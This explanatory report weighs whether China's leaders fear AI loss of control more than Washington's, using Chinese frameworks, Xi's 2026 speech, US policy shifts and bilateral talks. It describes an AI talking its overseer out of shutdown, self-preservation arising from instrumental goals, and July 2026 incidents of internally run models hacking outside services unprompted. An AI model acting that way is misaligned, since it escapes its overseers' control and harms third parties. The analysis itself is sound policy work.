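# Policy proposals that assume Beijing fears losing control of AI more than Washington does

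## What does it mean to say that Beijing worries more about losing control of AI?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and each treats the other as its chief rival in the field. Some American and Chinese writers argue that China's leaders take the danger of AI escaping human control more seriously than America's leaders do, and that diplomacy could make use of this difference. Their proposals for Washington range from technical briefings for Chinese officials to agreed limits on what either side may build. In these arguments, "Beijing" and "Washington" mean each government's top leaders, who in China are the leaders of the Communist Party under Xi Jinping.

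### Loss of control, misuse and political control

Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer reliably oversee, correct or shut down an AI system. *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025) records an example from Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. One person holds the switch that turns off a system much cleverer than any human. The system can do nothing except talk to that person. It tells the person that without it the electricity will stop and the world will starve, so the person leaves the switch alone, even though it works.

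Hinton argues that a system might resist control because, if it sets its own intermediate steps, it will work out that it has to stay in existence to reach any goal. Self-preservation can therefore appear without anyone having asked for it. He gave much the same account to an audience in Shanghai in July 2025, according to Yicai's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*.

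Nothing that drastic has happened. Some of the closest cases came to light in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, disclosed that models they were running internally had hacked outside organisations. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. She calls the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control could look like. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed, so the loss of control was partial and short.

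Misuse differs from loss of control in that the AI system does what its user intends, as when it helps a terrorist design a biological weapon. Hinton thinks misuse is the more urgent problem, but he separates the two because they give governments different reasons to cooperate. He told Zhao that no government wants AI to take over, and that neither the United States nor China wants new viruses to become easy to make. He expects no cooperation on cyberattacks, fake videos or autonomous weapons, where the two countries' interests clash.

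Losing control of AI can also mean that a state loses political control over what AI says. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI, but not in the way US*, describes rules that require developers to register most new public-facing models with the Chinese government and pass a battery of tests before release. Officials do not want chatbots saying the "wrong" things about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square. A chatbot that does so is outside the censor's control, even though any engineer could switch it off in a second. In an essay of 13 September 2026 about his fears of AI, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, put damage to social stability first and cyberthreats second. Thorbecke, in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, notes that he did not mention human extinction.

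The Chinese language makes these dangers easy to confuse. Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that the word *anquan* means both safety and security. It can cover anything from a runaway system to a politically awkward answer. Senior Party leaders called for "controllable" AI for years, and Sheehan reads the early uses as meaning national control over the technology, free of foreign dependence. So a Chinese official's call for controllable AI is weak evidence that the official fears losing control of it, until the context shows which kind of control the official meant.

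The categories overlap in one case, when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) breaks into computers without human oversight. That is both a cyberthreat and a small loss of control. Kevin Xu, a technology investor, told AFP that this "would rank very high among the Chinese government's biggest concerns", in a report Hürriyet Daily News published as *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*.

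A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download and run, so its maker cannot recall it. In this debate, export controls are American limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Official dialogue (Track 1) takes place between governments, while unofficial dialogue (Track 2) brings together scholars, former officials and companies. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023, are part of Track 2.

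### The premise and the people who voice it

The advice to Washington rests on the premise that China's leaders worry more about losing control of AI than American leaders do. Hinton is the best-known proponent of this view. According to Chang and Hsiao's *AI guru warns superintelligence could endanger humanity; praises China's AI governance*, he told the Financial Times in September 2025 that many Chinese officials had a deeper understanding of AI's existential risks. He criticized Western governments, especially the American one, for regulating too little. To support his favorable view of the Chinese, he cited their leaders' engineering backgrounds and his own invitations to Shanghai, where he had discussed the danger.

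He repeated the point that December. Chinese leaders were "far more likely" to grasp the existential threat, he told Zhao, "because a lot of the leadership are engineers". He saw no prospect of working with the United States while Donald Trump was president, and suggested that China, some European countries and perhaps Singapore and South Korea start without it. In November 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 carried his interview with the American programme Firing Line under the headline *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026) ("China's understanding of AI is much deeper than the US government's").

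This is weak evidence. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) records one of the contacts, a meeting with the city's Party secretary, Chen Jining, on 24 July 2025. Chen called AI a strategic priority for Shanghai's development and spoke of building a robust governance framework. The host of a large AI conference would say this to a famous guest whatever he privately thought.

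The argument from engineering could also support the opposite conclusion, since engineers may be quicker to believe that a technology is manageable. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told AFP that Beijing sees AI as "something closer to electricity or the automobile", very useful and ultimately manageable through regulation. The introduction to *Chinese AI*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Tse, also describes a country "run by engineers" and infers that its government is cautious and sober. But part of the introduction's evidence is that China does not seem "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI with general human-level abilities is coming soon. A government that doubts such systems are near has less reason to fear them, so its sobriety may be a sign that it worries less about losing control.

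Hinton's remarks are also mostly about understanding, while the premise is about worry. The two often go together, but a leader can understand a danger well and still worry more about other dangers.

The Center for American Progress reaches a related view without relying on anyone's education. The Party's core interest is to keep power, and a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. On this reading, the Party believes it has its own laboratories under control but fears that an American one will rush out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. This is conjecture, and the think tank presents it that way ("If true"), but it is a more plausible motive than admiration for Hinton's arguments. If it is right, Beijing has a reason to want limits on American laboratories but no obvious reason to accept limits on its own, which is a problem for anyone hoping for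 Chinese restraint.

### The rival assumption: China will not pause

The more common assumption in Washington is that China won't pause, whatever it may fear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at a Breitbart News event on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." At the same event he said "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). In June he had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

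In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he hears from people in the industry. They say America must slow down before it builds a machine intelligence that escapes human control, but it can slow down only if China does, and China won't, so America can't. People who reason this way may be very frightened of AI, since they begin with the danger of losing control of it. But their conclusion depends on a forecast that China won't slow down, and Thompson complains that those who rely on this forecast often preface it by saying they are no experts on China.

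The premise and this forecast could both be true. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) describes Chinese officials who recognise the threat in writing but have no intention of slowing down while their laboratories trail the American ones. China's foreign ministry dismissed calls to slow frontier models that same September. If Mint's account is correct, Hinton can be right about what Chinese leaders understand and Bessent right about what they will do.

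Despite his forecast, Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China eight days after the Breitbart event, according to Curi and Caputo's *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (2026). By November he was describing an official dialogue in which the two governments would compare how they test advanced models and alert each other to serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that he did not commit to limiting AI development. The same article quotes Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails" while claiming that China had no such restrictions. That claim is wrong as it stands, because China requires the registration and testing that Chan describes, although those rules deal mainly with political and social harms.

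### How the older picture turned round

A few years ago, people commonly thought that Americans worried about losing control of AI while the Chinese were indifferent. Prominent Western scientists were warning of catastrophe, and the American and British governments founded institutes to test advanced models. Sheehan writes that for most of the five years before 2024, it was unclear whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared the concern.

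In China, views shifted first among scientists. Wen Gao, who had once briefed the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper in 2021 on an "intelligence explosion" and the countermeasures needed against it. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Andrew Yao, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, spoke up more often and joined Hinton in signing a warning about extreme risks. Academics have unusual influence on Chinese policymaking because they fill the government's advisory bodies, while company executives dominate the American debate. In October 2023 Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, which included a call to keep AI always under human control. A major Party decision in July 2024 called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI, though Sheehan found it unclear which risks the Party had in mind.

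The American position changed under the Trump administration, which made "dominance" in AI its stated aim and resisted regulation. Anyone comparing official statements in 2025 could easily conclude that Beijing was now more worried than Washington. But Sheehan wrote that China's leaders remained "just as, if not more, worried" about falling further behind the United States. He was comparing that fear with the same leaders' fear of losing control of AI, so his article does not establish that Beijing fears losing control more than Washington does.

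### Five claims in one

The premise does its work in a policy argument only if several separate things are true:

1. Beijing fears loss of control in the sense defined above, and not merely misuse or political disorder.
2. It fears this more than Washington does.
3. The fear reaches those who decide, beyond the scientists and advisers who voice it most.
4. It makes those people willing to accept limits on China's own AI.
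5. It will last as long as the policy built on it.

Chan disputes the premise. He says existential danger is not central to Chinese policymaking, because Chinese companies have less computing power and think AI development is still a long way from escaping its makers' control. The officials Mint describes satisfy the first claim but not the fourth. The second claim could become false without anything changing in China. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". If an American president comes to mean that seriously, Washington's level of concern will move closer to Beijing's, which would also cast doubt on the fifth claim.

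Someone who is fairly confident of each claim can easily overestimate the chance that all five are true. Suppose, for illustration, that they give the first claim an 80 per cent chance, and each later claim an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8^5, or about one in three. It therefore matters how many of the claims a proposal depends on.

The proposals are of three kinds. Outreach means that American officials or scientists approach Chinese counterparts about shared dangers, for instance with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack. Red lines are capabilities, behaviours or uses of AI that both sides agree not to allow, such as those Chinese and Western scientists recommended at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. Leverage means using Chinese worry to obtain a concession, on the theory that a frightened government will give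 something up for safety.

The Center for American Progress recommends an "AI red phone", a direct line by which each government could warn the other of a serious AI incident. This proposal depends on something like the first claim, since Beijing must want to hear about a system that has escaped control, though a government that feared only cyberattacks would probably want the line as well. It also depends a little on the third, because somebody with authority has to answer. It does not require Beijing to be the more worried of the two, or either side to build anything more slowly. Xi and Trump agreed on a channel of this kind in September 2026, the same month that Beijing was rejecting calls for a slowdown. An attempt to use Chinese fear to secure a halt to some line of Chinese research would depend on the fourth claim, and would fail if the officials in Mint's account are typical.

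## Which government worries more, and has the answer changed?

Most of what outsiders know about Beijing's fears comes from published texts. These were written by people with very different amounts of power over what Chinese companies build, from Xi Jinping to committees of engineers. Washington's view is also hard to summarise, because American politicians, officials and company heads contradict each other in public, and some changed their positions between early 2025 and December 2026.

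### What Chinese officials and experts have put in writing

The most detailed Chinese text on the subject is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, adopted it on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework*. TC260 issued it jointly with the national computer emergency response centre. Both bodies sit under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) lists leading laboratories, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors. The framework was therefore written by people who advise the regulator and write its technical standards, and it has no legal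 force.

The drafters cover nearly thirty risks. Loss of control is clearest in a new appendix on trustworthy AI, which lists it first among its principles. The drafters want developers to build human control into the critical stages of a system, so that people keep the final decision. For "extreme situations" they suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control". These measures address loss of control in the strict sense, since controlling what a chatbot says about politics wouldn't require an emergency stop.

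Some Chinese experts took this as a real change. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese-language explainer that the new version brought existential risks, such as uncontrollable AI behaviour, into policy considerations. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the shift towards keeping technology under human control a "major leap". He said the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Wang was writing on the regulator's own website, where one would expect praise, but he could have praised the framework without mentioning human survival.

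Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework's main audience is domestic. This matters because the passages on loss of control could be diplomacy if the drafters wrote mainly for foreigners. Some evidence does point to a foreign audience. Both versions came out with an official English translation, and the drafters presented the original version as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. But the regulator released version 2.0 during China's own cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. TC260 has also used the framework in its work on standards. Four months after version 1.0, it published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement the framework, and ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

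This makes the framework decent evidence of what Chinese experts think, but weaker evidence of what the Party will do. According to Sheehan and Singer, control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect that to change. The finished standards they mention cover labels on AI-generated content, not an emergency stop. They find that China "currently weighs development opportunities more heavily than risk in both rhetoric and practice". But they add that, by going into technical detail, Beijing may be giving real weight to safety talk that had been mostly symbolic. They wrote this in October 2025, so it doesn't account for anything that happened in 2026.

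Open-weight models are a good test of how much Beijing worries about losing control of AI, since a company can shut down only the systems it runs itself. The framework contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models, but its proposed remedy is more assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. Ten months later, Xi was still urging the world to "encourage open source". A government that mainly feared losing control of AI would probably be warier of models that nobody can recall. But Beijing might think today's models are too weak for this to matter, which would fit Chan's account of how Chinese companies see the danger.

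Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the framework's yearly updates as a way for the Cyberspace Administration to keep its influence over AI policy through TC260. The regulator may have this motive and still be sincerely worried about AI risks, but regular new editions don't by themselves show that worry is rising.

Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in 2025 as their counterpart to the British and American government institutes for AI safety. Its creation is some evidence of Chinese concern, because a country that didn't care about AI safety would have little need for such a body. But Geopolitechs expected a new world AI organisation, which China was promoting, to replace it as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. A safety institute typically tests models,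 while a world organisation would give China a forum in which to lead other countries. If the forecast is right, CnAISDA is better evidence of China's wish for a say in international AI governance than of its fear of runaway systems.

### What Xi said in July 2026

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first time attending in person (Vaid 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). No Chinese text on AI carries more authority than a speech by Xi, because officials at every level have to study and quote his words.

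Xi made four points, and the second was about risk. ECNS's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) summarises him as saying that AI must be "secure and controllable" and always under human control. The Chinese wording is more specific. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency, quotes Xi as calling for timely improvement of measures to prevent *shikong* (失控), the ordinary Chinese term for loss of control. He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Early in the speech, which Xinhua published in English as *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he also asked how humans are "to get along with thinking machines", which suggests that he doesn't see AI only as a tool for spreading rumours.

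Premier Li Qiang had already raised the subject in June, at the Summer Davos meeting in Dalian. He warned that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation, according to the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). The OECD's text is a machine-written summary, so the quoted phrase may not be exact. If the phrase is accurate, China's two most senior state officials both spoke of losing control within a month, and Li did so before the American companies disclosed that their models had hacked outsiders.

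Xi opened the speech, however, with growth. He called AI a "rare, historic opportunity" and asked for more open source, more applications and faster upgrading of industry. Even in his point about risk, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. This is a standard Chinese complaint about American technology restrictions, so the passage on controlling AI is also an argument against export controls. Xi compared AI to a swift horse that should run both fast and steadily. Xinhua's reporters then assured readers that keeping AI controllable did not mean shackling its development.

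Foreign guests were an important part of the audience. The introduction to DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a discussion among specialists hosted at Stanford, calls the Shanghai conference a crucial venue for Beijing to pitch an alternative model of AI development to the world. A speaker there has every reason to sound responsible. But Beijing has evidently adopted the line about risk awareness at home as well. On 1 December the Party's main newspaper quoted it in People's Daily's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) ("Speed up building a secure and controllable system of AI development"), and called security and control an increasingly important precondition of high-quality development. It is less clear what the line commits anyone to, since the newspaper treats control as something that makes development go better.

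Xi had shown a similar order of priorities to a domestic audience. At an April 2025 study session of the Politburo, the Party's about two dozen top leaders, he called for self-reliance, putting applications first, and "healthy and orderly" development of AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025).

### What the state security minister left out

Chen Yixin's article of 13 September 2026 is the best source to check the speech against, because he was writing for officials and went into detail. The original appeared in 中国网信 (*China Cyberspace*), the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) called it one of the clearest accounts to date of how China assesses the dangers of AI.

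Chen lists six risks. The financial site 金融界 reposted them in Chinese, in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026):

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and armies of bots to spread rumours, which threatens political security.
2. AI makes it faster and cheaper to find software flaws and attack critical infrastructure.
3. Foreign spies collect more data, and careless Chinese users leak it to foreign AI products.
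4. Countries with a lead in AI use technology controls and closed systems to hold others back.
5. Opaque algorithms, misuse of data and automated decisions disrupt social governance, while the law lags behind.
6. AI changes how wars are fought.

An AI system escaping human control is not one of the six. Chen comes closest under social governance, where he worries that it is hard to assign responsibility when a system decides by itself. Under espionage, he mentions the open-source agent tools that became a craze in China in early 2026, but he fears that a person could take over the user's device remotely.

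Chen's choice of examples is more telling. He illustrates the cyber risk with two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He presents them as evidence of what some countries and organisations can now do but, as Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, doesn't claim that anyone has used them against China. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that some of their models had broken into other organisations without being told to. Those break-ins would have been an excellent example for an official who was very worried about loss of control, but Chen's list of risks doesn't mention them.

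His remedies have the same slant. The first is to uphold the Party's overall leadership, including its control of the internet and data, according to Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網, *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅*, 2026). He also wants a platform for supervising AI safety, better early warning, and more international cooperation. All of these could help with a runaway system, although he proposes them for other purposes. He sets out Xi's instructions on AI before he discusses any risk. In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), these instructions make innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement".

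Chen's list of AI threats may simply reflect his job. He runs China's intelligence service and secret police, and people in that job write about subversion and spies. In April he had published a general survey of threats to China in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists the survey's categories as foreign-backed subversion, hegemonic coercion, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the great-power technology contest. His AI list looks like the same worldview applied to a new technology. A science minister might have written a different list, and an American intelligence chief might have written one much like Chen's.

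Two months after Xi had spoken about preventing loss of control, a senior security official wrote at length about the dangers of AI but did not include loss of control among the main risks. That would be strange if the leadership regarded it as the chief danger, though the article doesn't show that Beijing is indifferent to it.

### Two slippery words

Much of this evidence depends on two Chinese words. *Anquan* covers both safety and security, as Sheehan explained in 2024, and official translators switch between the two. When Xi asks for AI to develop in an *anquan* direction, Xinhua translates the word as "safe". When he asks for AI to be *anquan kekong*, the English version of his Shanghai speech uses "secure and controllable". An American who reads only the translations could think that Xi had changed the subject. Chinese readers see the same word both times, often with national security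 in mind. A long People's Daily article from June 2026, *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展*, opens by saying that AI is reshaping the boundaries of national security and has become a key variable in it.

*Shikong* (loss of control) is less precise than it sounds. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, found no established definition of the term for AI in the Chinese literature. It gives the term two dimensions in general use: a thing no longer works according to set rules or people's wishes, or humans have lost the ability to operate and manage it.

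These are very different levels of danger. If *shikong* means breaking set rules, the word covers a chatbot that gives a forbidden answer about Taiwan, though that is nothing like the runaway system Hinton has in mind. A Chinese official can therefore sincerely warn about *shikong* while thinking of something Western readers would call a malfunction.

Xi probably meant more than Party control or freedom from foreign suppliers, since his speech called for keeping AI under *human* control. The distinction between human and Party control may matter little to China's leaders. Sheehan and Singer write of the risk that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". But the two fears lead to different policies. Fear for the Party's power leads to tests of what chatbots say about Taiwan, which China already requires. Fear of systems that nobody can stop would lead to tests of whether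 a model resists shutdown or copies itself, which matter even if its political answers are all acceptable to the Party.

### Advisers, and the problem of picking quotations

The frankest Chinese warnings come from scientists. In February 2026 *China Daily* published *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (2026), an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that discusses an open letter calling for a temporary ban on developing AI far cleverer than people. Weeks later, Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering discussed the risks of AI agents in *China Daily*'s *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026). Both men belong to institutions that advise the state, and the censors plainly allow the topic.

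The editors put a note above both interviews that the views "don't necessarily represent those of China Daily". The note could be boilerplate and isn't evidence of a secret Politburo line, but it is a reminder that Zeng doesn't necessarily speak for Beijing. American newspapers interview frightened scientists too, and nobody takes those interviews as a guide to what the president thinks. Chinese scientists do have more access to policymakers, as Sheehan has argued, so the leadership is likelier to have heard their concerns, but that doesn't show that it shares them.

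Selective quotation makes the problem worse. Xi seems worried if one quotes the Shanghai speech's sentence about human control, and in a hurry if one quotes its "rare, historic opportunity," though both quotations are accurate. A collection of Chinese warnings can show that the concern exists, but it can't show how much the concern weighs against everything else, because it includes only the warnings.

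Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua, argues in *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* ("What is AI's greatest risk?") (2025) that the definition of AI risk has itself become a field of international competition, with states and companies promoting the account of risk that suits their interests. Her point applies to Beijing, since a speech that combines calls for human control of AI with opposition to technology restrictions suits a country that has fewer advanced chips than its rival. It also applies to American laboratories, which have stressed the risks of China's rise in AI while asking for freedom to build.

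### Washington in 2025

The second Trump administration began by treating worry about AI as an obstacle. On his first day back, in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

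These were signals about priorities, but the American record was less one-sided than the speeches suggest. CAISI kept testing models, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed agencies to assess frontier models for national security risks and to fund research on controlling AI systems. American officials who worried about loss of control therefore still had a programme to work in, even while the politicians above them avoided the word "safety".

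Washington may even have been ahead in its technical work. Sheehan and Singer wrote that October that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one. The gap could reflect experience and computing power more than concern, so it doesn't prove that Washington worried more. But it weakens any argument that infers how prepared a government is directly from what its leaders say.

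### How Washington changed in 2026

The change in 2026 began with hacking, when models such as Claude Mythos became able to carry out cyberattacks that had previously only been forecast. By the time of Xi's speech in July, the two governments were taking what DigiChina called "tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models". These measures mostly show fear that the other country, or a criminal, could misuse a model, which looks a lot like the fear in Chen's article.

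The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July were different because they involved no human attacker. Members of Congress noticed them, and on 6 August the House website of Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, carried *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). The article says that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days, targeted a customer of another AI company, and used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services. It adds that a human who did this would have committed a felony.

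Eleven months before Lieu's office proposed a kill switch, a Chinese standards committee recommended "one-click control" for extreme situations. Neither proposal was binding, but the Chinese one was more official. It came from the regulator's own experts and could become a standard fairly quickly, whereas Lieu belonged to what was then the minority party and could not pass anything by himself. Lieu's office, however, was responding to an actual event and was clear about which kind of control had failed.

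Others in Washington thought the reaction far too mild. *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (The National Interest, 7 August 2026) complained that "barely anyone treated it as a scandal" and called for stronger federal oversight. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank known for its hard line on America's rivals, posted the article on its website, so the demand for oversight did not come only from the political left. The complaint counts against the idea that Washington as a whole had become alarmed by early August.

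The companies went further than the politicians. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI capabilities were outpacing safeguards, and he proposed coordination between companies, the United States and other democracies. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI also called for a slower pace. Their alarm matters because they see the newest models first, but "Washington" in the premise means the country's leaders. Comparing Amodei's essay with Chen's article therefore doesn't show that Washington now worries more, because it compares a company with a ministry.

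The executive branch's position shifted more slowly and less clearly. Between June and November, Bessent went from warning of a Chinese lead to describing a system for exchanging warnings about serious incidents, which suggests he expected such incidents. But he never committed to limits, and he still feared falling behind China.

Trump's level of worry is the hardest to judge. He had spent the previous year promoting American dominance, and his later remarks in favour of guardrails don't show that he is afraid of losing control of AI. He might want a deal with Xi for reasons largely unrelated to that danger. A president's casual remarks are weak evidence of how worried he is, whether they support guardrails or oppose them.

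Democrats won control of Congress and its spending power in the November midterms, but the executive branch still runs foreign policy, according to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of its scholars' post-election commentary. The new members take their seats in January 2027, so as of December they have passed nothing. The election will give more power to politicians who already worried about losing control of AI, such as Lieu, but it doesn't show that anyone in the White House worries more.

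### Where the three claims stand in December 2026

People who compare the two governments often set a speech that Xi's staff prepared carefully against something Trump said to reporters and may have dropped by the end of the day. Fairer comparisons make the gap look smaller. Framework 2.0 resembles the AI Risk Management Framework of America's standards agency, as Sheehan and Singer themselves point out. CnAISDA's counterpart is CAISI, and Zeng Yi's is someone like Hinton or Amodei. Lieu has no fair Chinese counterpart, because a member of China's legislature who publicly demanded that the government do more could not expect to keep his job. For the same reason, Beijing looks more united than it probably is. If some Politburo members think talk of runaway AI is nonsense, outsiders have no way to find out.

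Beijing probably does fear losing control of AI, but this is one fear among many. Xi has named the danger, Li seems to have done so too, and the regulator's experts have proposed concrete measures against it that can't be explained by worry about chatbots giving awkward answers. Chen's list suggests that loss of control ranks below political stability, cyberattack and dependence on foreign technology as a concern. It is fair to say that Beijing takes loss of control seriously, but not that it is driven by fear of it.

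As of December 2026, the evidence no longer supports with any confidence the view that Beijing fears losing control of AI more than Washington does. In mid-2025 that was a reasonable reading of what the two leaderships said, though not of what their technical agencies were able to do. Since then, the July incidents have happened to American companies, members of Congress have publicly treated them as failures of control, and American officials have helped set up a line for warning China about the next one. Xi still speaks about loss of control with more conviction than Trump, but this is weak evidence because Xi's speeches are written to sound consistent and Trump's remarks are not. Both governments seem to fear the other's lead in AI more than they fear losing control of it.

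The language of losing control of AI has certainly reached China's decision-makers. Xi used it in the most prominent speech on AI he could have given, and the Party's newspaper was still repeating his line in December. There is much less sign that the fear has changed their decisions. The Party still encourages open-weight models, and political content was the core driver of its binding rules as of Sheehan and Singer's October 2025 review. A compulsory test of whether new models can resist shutdown would be far stronger evidence than another speech, especially if it forced a Chinese company to delay a release.

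## How has Beijing behaved when the two governments talked?

Xi can call for human control of AI in a speech without giving anything up. Negotiators have to ask for some things and concede others, so the official talks are better evidence of whether fear makes Beijing willing to accept limits on its own AI. There have been few such talks. Between May 2024 and November 2026, the two governments held at least two meetings about AI, and four summits between their presidents produced announcements on the subject.

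### Geneva and the nuclear statement, 2024

The talks began with a meeting between Xi and Joe Biden near San Francisco in November 2023. According to a May 2026 article in the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up an emergency line for AI. The two sides met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China's delegation was led by Yang Tao, the diplomat who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, rather than by a scientist or a technology regulator. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side.

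Each government published its own summary of the talks. The White House said it had raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). Beijing said it had taken a "stern stance" on American restrictions. Both acknowledged that AI carries risks, but only in very general terms.

Four people who attended later gave the Los Angeles Times a blunter account. They said the Americans arrived with high hopes and brought up runaway AI, but the Chinese delegates dismissed the worry as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The newspaper doesn't say which delegation the four belonged to, but they describe the Americans' disappointment. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the paper that the Chinese weren't as convinced as Americans that human-level AI was coming, so loss of control struck them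 as "a bit abstract".

This is the most direct evidence of how Chinese officials have responded to the subject in private, and it counts against the idea that Beijing was the more frightened side in 2024. But a delegation under orders to complain about chips would have changed the subject whatever its members believed. The American election was also months away, so Beijing had little reason to offer anything to an administration that might soon be gone. And runaway AI was in fact fairly theoretical in May 2024, more than two years before the Hugging Face attack.

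In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that this sentence took more than a year to negotiate. He blames China's general suspicion of American proposals for reducing risk and its reluctance to be seen to differ from Russia, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. If his dates are right, the negotiation started before the Geneva meeting, which makes it hard to accept the claim in the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) that the meeting led to the statement. Sullivan says the Geneva meeting produced no significant results, though it helped both sides identify areas of risk that needed more work.

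The nuclear statement is the clearest case of China accepting a limit on its own use of AI, but the limit is narrow. The Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is broader than the sentence Sullivan quotes. That sentence would still allow a government to use AI to detect incoming missiles or advise a commander, provided a human decides whether to fire. Neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision, so China probably gave up very little by agreeing. The statement also addresses humans handing a decision to a machine, whereas Hinton worries about a machine that humans can't switch off.

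### The gap, and the Beijing summit of May 2026

Official talks on AI then stopped for about two years. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to resume the dialogue and that they "didn't seem particularly interested". As a Democrat describing his successors, he may be biased, but his account fits the Trump administration's public statements in 2025. The gap is therefore poor evidence that Beijing was reluctant to talk. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at the World Economic Forum in Davos for the official dialogue to resume.

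The arrival of Claude Mythos alarmed both governments and changed Washington's mind. Before Trump's summit in Beijing on 13–15 May, American officials were quietly exploring an emergency channel, and one of them told reporters that the United States wanted to "open up a conversation". After the summit, China's Foreign Ministry announced a "constructive exchange" on AI and an agreement to set up an intergovernmental dialogue.

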